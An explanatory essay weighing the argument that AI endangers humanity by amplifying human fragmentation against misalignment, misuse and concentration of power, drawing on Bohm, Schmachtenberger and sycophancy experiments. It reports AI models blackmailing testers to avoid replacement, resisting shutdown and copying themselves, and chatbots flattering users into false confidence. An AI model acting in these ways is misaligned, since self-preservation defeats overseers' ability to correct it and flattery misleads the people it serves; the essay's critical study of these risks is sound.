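# Whether AI threatens human existence by amplifying human fragmentation, and how this compares with misalignment, misuse and concentration of power

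## What an existential threat is, and four ways AI might be one

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or ruins humanity's future beyond repair. Researchers, company executives and governments disagree about how likely that is and how it would happen. In the best-known accounts, the danger is that AI systems might act against human interests, or that people might use them as weapons or to rule over others. Other writers argue that the danger comes from AI worsening faults humanity already has, such as errors of reasoning, divided beliefs and an inability to act together.

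Extinction from AI became a mainstream concern on May 30, 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk. The one-sentence statement places "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its signatories included more than 100 professors of AI, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable systems. Critics replied that some signatories were still funding the research they warned about, and that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. The statement also doesn't explain how AI would kill everyone, so its signatories could have had quite different scenarios in mind.

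Three and a half years later, people in AI safety are more alarmed and the dispute is unresolved. In November 2026, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. According to the same article, most people who worry about such risks think they are years away, and many outsiders reject the premises. Neither of the events Christiano described would by itself be an existential catastrophe.

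### Catastrophes with and without a recovery

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that could either wipe out intelligent life from Earth prematurely or cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of what that life might otherwise have become. If this happens, it is an existential catastrophe. Bostrom reached this definition by grading risks on how many people they affect, counting future generations, and how badly they affect them. Existential risks rank highest on both measures. A global catastrophe does severe harm worldwide, but humanity could still recover from it. His earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), made the same distinction using the words "endurable" and "terminal".

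Extinction is the most obvious existential catastrophe, but not the only one. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts them by the bad future they trap humanity in: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world with civilization intact "but locked into a terrible form". Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, gave examples of the last two in an interview with Andy Fitch. Survivors of a collapse might live as foragers forever because the disaster had ruined the environment they would need to rebuild. Or a totalitarian regime might take over the whole globe and hold people in what he calls "a world in chains".

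Permanent loss of control to AI belongs with that last kind. Ord compares humans in that position to chimpanzees, which are clever but still at the mercy of human decisions. Humans could be alive, numerous and even comfortable, and still have no say in what became of them. Whether losing control would be an existential catastrophe depends on whether humans could ever take it back and how much worse their future would be without it.

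A global catastrophe may not be an existential one, even if it kills most people. Suppose a war kills nine people in ten. It would be by far the worst disaster in history, with more than seven billion dead, but about 800 million people would remain, roughly the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century. Luisa Rodriguez, in research funded by the Forethought Foundation, examined this case with the addition of wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. She judged it "very unlikely" that extinction would follow within about a generation. Millions would starve, but others could live on stored food and fishing until the climate allowed ordinary farming again, which she estimates would take at most a decade.

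Rodriguez's arithmetic shows why the last survivors would be unlikely to die out. Suppose a much worse disaster leaves 8 million people in *n* separate groups, each with a probability *p* of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is *pⁿ*. With 800 groups of 10,000 people and a 99 percent chance of death for each group, that is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it is 45 percent, though one has to believe that a community of 100,000 would almost never survive. Rodriguez acknowledges that these results depend heavily on independence. A single cause that strikes every group at once, such as a pathogen that travels between them, would make the true figure higher. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not only when somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people are left.

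Rodriguez calls this a first step, and parts of it rest on popular books and a few hours' reading. It also doesn't address whether the survivors would rebuild. Bostrom expects that they would, even after a complete collapse, and concludes that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse should explain why recovery would fail. But *Population After a Catastrophe* compares three models of population growth and finds that a full recovery is unlikely after a major global catastrophe. It adds that if the world did recover, people's values would probably be very different from today's.

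Whether a war that kills nine in ten people counts as existential depends partly on how the loss is measured. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses measuring it in potential or in expected value, which is the average worth of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. If the 800 million survivors could rebuild but probably would not, humanity's potential has survived, but the expected value of its future may have collapsed. Bostrom and Ord both define the term by potential, so on their usage the war is a global catastrophe but not an existential one, unless something also prevents recovery.

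Some philosophers think the distinction matters more than any other in the subject. Bostrom quotes Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity and one that kills everybody. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the second difference was far greater, because the Earth may stay habitable for a billion years and only the war that kills everybody would rule out all the human history that could follow. The distinction is useful even to people who reject his valuation, because it determines what they have to prove. Someone who argues that AI threatens human existence by making wars more likely or deadlier also has to show why humanity would not recover.

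### What language models and agents are

Most current arguments about AI concern large language models, the programs behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A language model is a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, which start out random. During training, developers run enormous amounts of text through it. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next, and an algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the one that did. These adjustments reduce a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the actual next word. The penalty is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is near 0. To get a low average penalty over trillions of words, the network has to capture more than grammar. For example, a network that captures some chemistry predicts chemistry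 textbooks better, so training favors networks that do.

This produces a program that can continue any document but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers therefore train it further with rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. People compare pairs of answers, and the algorithm makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Developers also set tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass a test or solving a mathematics problem with a known solution, and reward success. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. It is harder to apply where nobody can quickly judge whether an answer is good.

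Developers choose what to reward and then test the resulting system, but they never write its goals or opinions into it line by line. The reward may not match what they wanted, and answers that people like are not always true.

An AI agent is a language model that another program runs in a loop with tools. The user supplies a goal. The model writes an action, such as a web search or a computer command, and the program carries it out and returns the result. This cycle repeats until the task is done or someone stops it. An agent can therefore do damage directly, for example by deleting files, while a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it.

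### How capable agents were by late 2026

The most widely quoted measurement comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. Its researchers time skilled humans on software tasks and give the same tasks to an AI system. They then estimate the system's "50 percent time horizon", which is how long humans need for tasks that the system completes with a 50 percent success rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

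METR's confidence interval for the second figure is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few that could show its limit. Equal multiples on this scale also don't mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

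A second measurement is of how much AI contributes to AI development. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported on November 5, 2026. They estimated that benchmark scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), and they attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that human researchers still controlled the process and used the models largely as assistants. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, as Mother Jones reported, and METR depends on the company's goodwill for access.

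*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), released on November 20, presents METR's newer tests of publicly available models, including some tests that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that progress on some skills was still exponential, but when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

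Data from inside the companies support this. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data on the work that OpenAI and Google staff give to AI. The tasks AI completed were far shorter than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's internal horizon, at an 80 percent success rate, also grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October 2026. These data may partly reflect which jobs employees choose to hand over, and Naam had little from Anthropic, which has not released comparable detail. Still, real work, unlike benchmark tasks, is often neither self-contained nor easy to mark, which probably affects how well AI performs.

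It seems that by late 2026 agents could do many hours' worth of well-specified programming but were much weaker where the goal was vague or success was a matter of opinion. Even such uneven ability can do damage. The Indian Express mentions several high-profile incidents of hacking by autonomous agents earlier in 2026.

### Four threat models

A threat model describes the causal chain by which something AI can do could lead to a harm, naming who or what acts at each step. Nuclear winter is an example from outside AI: leaders launch missiles, cities burn, smoke rises into the upper atmosphere, harvests fail for years and people starve. Writing out the chain lets critics say which step they doubt. Climate scientists who dispute nuclear winter mostly argue about the smoke, which they can do without settling how likely nuclear war is.

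Writing out the steps also helps because a plausible story can make a threat seem more likely than it is. If a chain has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole chain has only about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), however natural each step sounds. But if several different chains could lead to the same harm, the harm is more likely than any one of them.

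For AI, four threat models differ chiefly in who or what causes the harm.

In the misalignment argument, the threat comes from the AI system itself, which pursues aims that its training produced but its developers did not intend. A capable enough system might resist correction because it would interfere with those aims. In this scenario, humanity dies out or permanently loses control.

In the misuse argument, a person wants to cause harm and AI supplies the skill they lack. The usual example is a terrorist who gets help making a pathogen. The system does what its user asks, so nothing has gone wrong with its aims.

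Concentration of power is the risk that a small group, perhaps company executives or the officials of one state, could use AI to gain control that nobody else can check or reverse. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and police, who could refuse to obey. If AI does their work instead, Ord's world in chains becomes a practical possibility.

Ordinary people already make reasoning errors, split into camps with incompatible beliefs and fail to act together when it would benefit them all. According to the amplification argument, AI use makes these faults more severe, faster or more widespread, until societies can no longer deal with dangers they would otherwise have survived. The argument doesn't require any person or AI to intend harm.

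Real events can combine these threats, but imagining a perfectly obedient AI helps to distinguish them. Misalignment would disappear, while misuse and concentrated power would remain and might get worse, since the AI would obey a terrorist or a dictator as readily as anyone else. Amplification would hardly change, because giving people exactly what they ask for may worsen their fragmentation. Amplification requires no malicious actor, but how it would end in catastrophe is less clear. Disagreement alone does not kill people, so catastrophe would require a further event, such as a war or a pandemic. Division may therefore turn out to be an existential risk factor, a condition that makes catastrophe more likely without being one itself.

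## The argument that AI amplifies a fault in human thinking

Long before chatbots, some people blamed humanity's worst dangers on a fault in how humans think. David Bohm (1917–1992), an American-born physicist with an unorthodox interpretation of quantum mechanics, made the version closest to what a few writers now argue about AI. In later life he spent years asking why people keep producing wars and environmental damage that hardly anyone wants.

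### Bohm on thought

*Thought as a System* (Bohm, 1992) is the edited transcript of a weekend seminar that Bohm gave to about fifty people in Ojai, California, in 1990. He started from a list of troubles that included nationalism, religious and racial hatred, ecological damage and the spread of nuclear and biological weapons. He said people attack these one at a time, like someone cleaning a river downstream while others pour in pollution upstream. In his view, the source of these troubles was thought.

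Bohm used "thought" in an unusual sense, to mean what thinking leaves behind in memory, which works automatically. Thinking itself goes on in the present, and a person who is thinking can notice mistakes. If adults keep telling a small child that some group of people is no good, the child will later react to that group without noticing any thinking. Bohm counted feelings as part of the same process. Someone whose friend is two hours late gets angry by dwelling on how inconsiderate the friend is, then calms down on learning that the train was delayed.

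The fault he called fragmentation is thinking of connected things as separate. His main example was the nation. The land often looks the same on both sides of a border, and the people living there are similar. British and French officials drew many of the borders in the Middle East. Once people accept a border, they treat it as a fact of nature. They think of everyone inside it as one people, even though those people quarrel constantly, and of everyone outside it as separate, even though they may depend on outsiders for oil or money. This leads to wars that the nation's founders never intended. People then try to stop the wars while refusing to give up the nation, so the conditions for the next war remain.

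Bohm called this last pattern "sustained incoherence". Everyone's thinking is incomplete, so everyone's plans sometimes go wrong. A sensible person then looks for the mistaken idea behind the bad result, but in sustained incoherence people keep the idea and fight its results. Bohm noticed that people correct themselves fairly easily in small matters but least well in the ones they care about most. He gave the example of a man who hates being exploited but lets flatterers take advantage of him again and again, because he won't give up the pleasure of being flattered.

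Much of this came out of Bohm's collaboration with Jiddu Krishnamurti (1895–1986), an Indian-born speaker and writer who rejected gurus, nationality and all authority in psychological matters. According to Pari Perspectives' *Bohmian Psychology* (2020), they met in 1961, worked together for twenty-five years and recorded dozens of conversations. The essay estimates that perhaps sixty percent of Bohm's psychology overlaps with Krishnamurti's, and traces the rest to Bohm's scientific background, his reading of Hegel, Freud and others, and his own ideas. It also explains more clearly why thought would fragment things. To define a word, people draw a boundary around what it covers. These boundaries are useful, but people tend to make them sharper than the things themselves are.

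Bohm's account of how intelligent people get stuck is often convincing, but it has two weaknesses as a theory of what endangers humanity. He supported it with everyday examples rather than experiments, and he had no clear test for telling a false division from a useful one. He agreed that clear thinking requires some distinctions. When a participant asked how to recognize when they go too far, he called it "a very subtle question" and moved on. The closest he came to a test was asking whether people are getting the results they intended, but plans also fail because of bad luck or because other people oppose them.

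The other weakness is that people can deal with the effects of fragmented thinking without changing how they think. Bohm himself listed the damage to the ozone layer, which came from chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans, among the effects of thought. By then governments had already signed the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which they went on to phase out those chemicals. They did this as sovereign nations, thinking about borders as they had before. Bohm might have replied that they had treated one symptom and left the disease alone. That's fair, but treating the deadly symptoms may be enough for humanity to survive.

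### From thought to AI

This argument extends easily to computers. In the foreword to Bohm's book, Lee Nichol explains that Bohm regarded human artifacts, including computer systems, as thought in a fixed form. On that view, AI is more of something humans have always had. Bohm also remarked that anybody can use science and technology without changing the frame of mind that governs how they use them, which is most of the amplification argument. Krishnamurti, who took up the subject of AI in 1980, thought machines would take over everything mechanical in human thinking within ten or fifteen years, though he did not expect them to rebel. He thought that people who had never developed anything beyond mechanical thinking would then decay faster.

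Martin LeFevre, a columnist who describes himself as a contemplative and philosopher, applies this language to current AI most directly. In an August 2024 column on the New Zealand news site Scoop, he called AI a "replication and huge enhancement" of human thought. He blamed thought's tendency to separate things for "runaway fragmentation", and blamed that fragmentation for pollution and habitat destruction. He did not yet say that AI was making the fragmentation worse, but in March 2026 he wrote in Davis Vanguard's *What AI Can Never Do Is What Human Beings Must Now Do* that AI will "replicate and catalyze the fragmentation of the Earth" unless people come to understand their own minds. His remedy is a meditative attention in which thinking stops. He offers no evidence that the world has become more fragmented since people started using AI, or that AI is the reason.

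Between those two columns, LeFevre changed his mind about what AI is. In 2024 he thought it foolish to spread fear about AI, and he called the idea that it has agency "specious" because it can decide only what people program it to decide. In 2026, quoting a source he didn't name, he wrote that AI systems were already outwitting programmers to avoid shutdown, trying to copy themselves and disobeying instructions. He may have been right to change his mind, since agents had become far more capable by then. But a system that resists its operators is misaligned, and it would be dangerous even to people who had overcome every fault Bohm described. LeFevre says that people who understand themselves will know how to manage AI, but he doesn't explain how that would help them shut down a system that was hiding its aims.

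Daniel Schmachtenberger, a speaker and writer on threats to civilization, gives the argument a mechanism in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023), an episode of Nate Hagens's podcast. He believes that many possible catastrophes, from engineered organisms to exhausted soils, share underlying causes, so preventing one of them only delays disaster a little. He calls this the "metacrisis". He says it arises because people pursue narrow goals, which they do because they perceive the world in fragments.

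A narrow goal is one that benefits certain people on certain measures for a certain period. Suppose an agency's budget depends on how many hungry people it feeds. Without meaning any harm, it may promote fertilizers that raise harvests but ruin soil and kill fish in coastal waters, because nobody is measuring the damage to soil and fish. Competition then discourages restraint, since a group that turns down a profitable technology because of its side effects loses ground to groups that adopt it. Schmachtenberger calls this a multipolar trap. All the parties would be better off if everyone held back, but none can safely do so alone.

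AI makes this worse, in his account, because it improves people's ability to reach almost any goal. Unlike a bomb, AI can help with drugs, weapons, advertising, mining and the design of better AI. If it lowers the cost of extraction, mines that were not worth opening become profitable. Hagens connects this with the Jevons paradox, in which using energy more efficiently leads people to use more of it. He says that energy efficiency has risen 36 percent since 1990 while energy use has risen 63 percent. Those figures don't show that efficiency caused the increase, because the world's population also grew by about half and consumption might have risen even more without the improvement.

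Schmachtenberger admits that AI could help cure cancers or produce cleaner energy, and says he would be an optimist about technology if incentives were different. He also says he isn't an AI expert. His argument about AI is mostly reasoning about incentives, and it depends on whether AI helps people pursue narrow goals more than it helps them notice and prevent the resulting damage.

Sornette, Lera and Wu, who study risk at a university in Shenzhen, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026). They begin with tests in which language models resorted to blackmail when the testers threatened to replace them or gave them conflicting goals. The researchers see this as familiar human behaviour. The models learned from human writing, which is full of threats, unequal treaties and take-it-or-leave-it offers, and used tactics that people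 use in similar positions.

Their larger claim is about societies. People have always had incompatible aims, but delay, distance and slow institutions have kept many of the resulting conflicts from reaching a crisis. Sornette and colleagues expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with broadly human-level abilities, to remove much of this protection. They describe advanced AI as an amplifier of "human strategies, incentives, and institutional incoherence", which would force people to face their disagreements faster than governments could adapt.

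The paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure the slack or how quickly AI is removing it. AI could also speed up governance, since courts, regulators and treaty inspectors can use it too. The paper predicts that governance will lag because it has lagged before, for example in arms races and financial crises. That is a reasonable guess, though governance did catch up in the case of the ozone treaty. The paper's explanation of blackmail also shows less than it suggests, because a model that blackmails people when its developers wanted it not to is misaligned, wherever it picked up the tactic.

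### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets out the whole chain from a habit of thought to the end of humanity. Put together, with the gaps filled in, their claims come to something like this:

1. People habitually divide in thought what is connected in fact, and take the divisions for features of the world.
2. Acting on those divisions, they keep producing conflict and damage that they do not want.
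3. The use of AI makes them do this faster, more severely or in more places.
4. Populations therefore lose the facts, sources and standards of evidence that their members had in common.
5. Without these, people cannot act together against dangers that threaten them all.
6. At least one such danger, if nobody stops it, will kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future.
7. Therefore AI threatens human existence.

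Anyone who concludes that AI threatens humanity *mainly* in this way would also have to show that this chain is more likely to end in catastrophe than misalignment, misuse or concentrated power.

The steps of the argument connect less well than they seem to, because "fragmentation" changes meaning between them. In the first three steps it means fragmented thought, which Bohm described as a mistake about what is separate from what. In step 4 it means the loss of shared facts and of shared ways to settle disputes about them. In step 5 it means what economists call a coordination failure, in which a group fails to do something together that would leave its members better off. These three problems often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

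The citizens of a country united behind a war may read the same newspapers, believe the same things and trust the same officials. Bohm would still call their thought badly fragmented, because they have mistaken a national border for a difference between kinds of people. AI could therefore bring people's beliefs closer together without correcting the fault Bohm had in mind, and could even make it worse.

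People can also act together without agreeing on much. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while holding incompatible beliefs about history, economics and each other's intentions. They needed to agree on how many missiles each could have and how to check. Step 5 is therefore too strong. People probably need to share only a small set of facts about the particular danger and have some reason to trust that others will do their part.

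Joint action can also fail when everybody is thinking well. In an example from Schmachtenberger and Hagens, a company that paid the full environmental cost of its raw materials would have to raise its prices and would lose customers. Its managers may fully understand the damage and still be unable to stop causing it on their own. Bohm missed this when he blamed thought for the weapons that outside powers had sold to the Middle East. A seller who saw the danger and withdrew might have lost the business to a competitor, so better thinking would not have been enough without an agreement among the sellers.

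A group's preferences can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. Suppose three equally large groups of voters rank three policies. The first prefers A to B and B to C, the second prefers B to C and C to A, and the third prefers C to A and A to B. Two-thirds of the voters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so the majority has no consistent ranking. Sornette and colleagues cite a general result of this kind, Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can always give a consistent result and also meet a few modest conditions of fairness. If this is what stops humanity from acting as one, people can't fix it by seeing more clearly.

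Because of these gaps, each step needs its own evidence. An experiment in which a chatbot makes someone more confident in a mistaken belief bears on step 3. But it is weak evidence about whether whole populations are losing a shared set of facts, and weaker evidence about whether governments could cooperate in a pandemic.

### Survival or a life worth living

The meaning of "existential" also shifts. In step 7 it concerns whether humanity survives with its future intact, but LeFevre often uses it differently. In the Davis Vanguard column he says he would rather die physically than inwardly, and he quotes a Berkeley literature professor who now discusses AI with students in "existential" terms, asking what it is doing to us as a species. In another column, published in Scoop in December 2025, he fears that people will become AGI's servants and lose the capacity to grow into full human beings,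 and he says explicitly that the danger isn't extermination by AGI.

Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, openly changed the meaning of "existential threat" in a 2023 essay for The Conversation, "AI is an existential threat – just not the way you think". He expected humanity to survive AI, but with a poorer way of life. He worried that people who leave their decisions to algorithms will gradually lose the ability to make judgments for themselves, along with other things that make them human.

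These are serious concerns, and a person could reasonably care about them more than about a small chance of extinction. They would count as existential in Bostrom's and Ord's sense only if the loss were drastic and permanent. Permanent servitude to machines would qualify, but a generation forgetting how to write an essay or weigh a decision would not if its children could learn again. LeFevre still hopes that enough people will awaken in time, and neither he nor Eisikovits shows that the damage could never be undone, so their arguments about the quality of life do not justify the same urgency as an argument about survival.

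Very few people seem to hold the strong version, in which AI threatens humanity's survival chiefly by amplifying fragmentation, though no one has counted. Schmachtenberger probably comes closest, because he traces catastrophe to fragmented perception and thinks the present civilization will destroy itself if it does not change course. But he sees AI as speeding up a process that began thousands of years ago, and he also worries about terrorists using AI and about uncontrolled AGI. LeFevre sounds more extreme but expects servitude rather than extinction. Sornette and colleagues are more concerned with conflicting goals than with mistaken thinking. Eisikovits rejects the strong version outright.

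### The Argument from Human Frailty

A weaker idea, that AI is dangerous because of human failings, is much more common. It usually appears in arguments *against* worrying about AI takeover. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected examples from interviews and press comments, including a warning about "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". They turned these into what they call the Argument from Human Frailty:

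1. AI poses an existential risk only if human frailty is present.
2. If so, people can reduce that risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios such as AI takeover.

The conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on such scenarios. "Frailty" here includes limited knowledge, bias, selfishness and recklessness, as well as the limitations of groups and organizations. People may show it when they design, use or regulate an AI system. Swoboda and colleagues mostly use "existential" to mean extinction, a narrower meaning than Bostrom's.

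They find step 5 unconvincing. Someone may have good reasons both to reduce human failings and to study takeover, and studying takeover may be the way to find out which failings matter. If a superintelligent AI got out of control, humanity might have only one chance to respond correctly, so general good practice with technology may not be enough.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt step 1. Researchers in different places might each publish a harmless result, and the results together might make something dangerous, though none of the researchers was careless or malicious. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is itself a frailty, as is combining results without checking the risks or handing research over to AI agents too casually. They think these answers have merit, but any technological disaster, traced back far enough, involves some person or group who lacked foresight. If every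 such case counts as frailty, step 1 is true of all technology and we learn nothing about AI from it.

Their last objection is that human frailties may be too deep to fix. Leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about AI risk that at least one side must be badly wrong, which casts doubt on humanity's ability to manage it. This objection weakens the case for making AI safe by improving people. But it supports the view that human failings make AI dangerous, since failings that nobody can fix will still be there when AI amplifies them. It also counts against the cure that Bohm and LeFevre propose. According to Pari Perspectives, Bohm compared the group dialogue he recommended to climbing Mount Everest. Billions of people are unlikely to achieve that before AI improves much further.

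The fragmentation argument can also be criticized as trivial. If every war, market failure and programming error is a case of fragmented thought, then the claim that AI amplifies fragmentation is compatible with anything that might happen. Misalignment and misuse also become cases of fragmented thought, by developers and terrorists respectively, which leaves no rival arguments to compare it with.

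A defender's best reply, I think most readers would agree, is to claim less.

A defender of the argument can drop the claim that human failings lie behind every AI risk, and claim only that AI use makes one specified failing worse and that this raises the chance of catastrophe. The defender has to name the failing before the harm occurs and say what would show that AI had not worsened it, or the claim becomes trivial. They should also count only harms that would remain if AI systems did exactly what people asked, so that the argument stays separate from misalignment.

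The claim then has a simple form. Take some danger such as a severe pandemic, and consider only the catastrophes that happen because people fail to respond together. Their probability is

P(danger) × P(failed response, given the danger) × P(catastrophe, given both).

The defender says that AI raises the middle term. If that term rose from a hypothetical 10 percent to 15 percent, this part of the risk would grow by half, whatever the other two terms were. Even if everyone is frail, the claim would be false if people who used AI made fewer mistakes, or if their mistakes had no effect on how governments respond.

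A tiny risk that grows by half is still tiny, so a defender who gives this reply can no longer call amplification the main danger without estimating the other terms and making the same estimates for misalignment, misuse and concentrated power. The reply also makes almost no use of Bohm's theory, because the failing that AI worsens could just as well be overconfidence or distrust as a mistake about what is separate from what.

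## How AI systems can strengthen one person's errors

If AI makes human failings worse, the effect should show up in individuals. An AI system can strengthen a person's mistake by agreeing with it, by learning a common bias and repeating it in exaggerated form, or by being right so often that the person stops checking. People already do these things to one another, so it matters whether AI does them more than other people do.

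### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Much of it probably comes from the stage of training in which people compare pairs of answers. These people often can't check which answer is more accurate, and an answer that matches what they already think tends to look better to them.

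Even a slight preference of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose two answers are equally accurate but one agrees with the user, and raters choose that one 55 percent of the time. Developers commonly train a second network, called a reward model, to predict such choices by scoring each answer. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is 1/(1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is the first answer's score minus the second's. A 55 percent preference means that the agreeing answer scores about 0.2 higher.

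The developers then train the language model to give higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior. If training finds the best trade-off between score and penalty, it multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(*d*/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that used to give the two answers equally often would now give the agreeable one 88 percent of the time.

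I made these numbers up for illustration would be the honest label for them, and real training also rewards accuracy.

A preference that people who rate a model's answers would hardly notice in themselves can become a strong tendency in the model. Something like this seems to have happened with an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after users complained about its flattery. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

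### Two people and one agreeable assistant

Suppose Anna is 60 percent confident that a new tax will raise unemployment, and Ben is 60 percent confident that it won't. Each asks an assistant, which agrees. Each treats this agreement as evidence because they think the assistant is three times as likely to agree with a true view as with a false one.

By Bayes' rule, Anna and Ben should each multiply the odds on their own view by three each time the assistant agrees. Confidence of 60 percent is odds of 1.5 to 1. One agreement raises the odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82 percent, and a second raises them to 13.5 to 1, or 93 percent. Both are now 93 percent confident, and one of them is wrong. The assistant would have agreed with either of them whatever the truth was, so its agreement gave them no evidence.

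Suppose an honest assistant, as reliable as they assumed, had twice supported Anna's view to both of them. Anna would still have reached 93 percent confidence in it, but Ben would have moved from 40 percent to 86 percent, so they would have almost agreed.

Even a partial suspicion that an assistant agrees with everybody can limit how much its agreement raises a person's confidence. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the assistant does this. If it doesn't, she thinks it agrees with true views 75 percent of the time and false ones 25 percent of the time, independently on each occasion. Her confidence then rises to only 68 percent after one agreement and 69 percent after two. After ten, it falls back to 61 percent, because an assistant that agrees ten times in a row probably agrees with everybody.

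Anna is mistaken about where her evidence comes from, and good reasoning alone won't correct that. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a model in which even an ideal Bayesian user, who updates perfectly on new evidence, spirals into false confidence. The user shares a hunch, the AI affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested a similar idea on 557 people, using a variant of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. In the original, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tests only sequences like 8, 10, 12 will keep getting a yes, even if the rule is just that the numbers increase. In the new version, AI systems supplied the feedback. People who saw unbiased examples found the rule about five times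 as often as those who used an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot suppressed discovery and raised confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. So ordinary chatbots can mislead people without special instructions, though a number puzzle gives people little reason to defend their first guess.

### Experiments on sycophancy

The best-known experiments concern personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models approved of what users had done or planned to do. On average, they approved 49 percent more often than people did. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the example of someone who left their trash hanging on a tree in a park without trash cans. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors should take their trash home, while GPT-4o called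 the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

These measurements are less clear than the headline figure suggests. The approval rate counts only replies that plainly approved or disapproved, and the median model gave 885 such replies to 3,027 general requests for advice. Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had condemned, and the models cleared 51 percent of those writers. But according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, the models had to choose between two verdicts, so choosing at random would have cleared about half. To tell flattery from ordinary disagreement with Reddit, one would also need to know how often the models condemned people whom the forum had cleared.

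The effects on people are better evidence. In three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States, Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive agreeable or disapproving replies. Two of the experiments used imaginary conflicts. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. Those with the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those with the disapproving one, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. In the imaginary conflicts, the effect on being in the right was roughly one and a half to two times as large, and the effect on willingness to make amends was roughly two to three times as large.

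A warm, humanlike tone made no difference to people's judgments of the conflict. In one experiment, the researchers told half the participants that a person had written the reply and the other half that an AI had. The first group trusted the reply more, but it changed their judgments no more than it changed the second group's. A human flatterer might therefore do as much damage per conversation as an AI. AI could still do more damage overall if it flatters more often and is always available.

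The main weakness is that the experiment compared a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as justified with one instructed to treat them as unjustified, so neither weighed the facts of a real conflict. The disapproving chatbot may have produced some of the difference by making people doubt themselves, perhaps wrongly. The researchers did not include a neutral condition because participants often read neutral replies as approval. The experiment shows that a chatbot's stance influences people, but it does not show that they ended up worse off than if they had talked to nobody.

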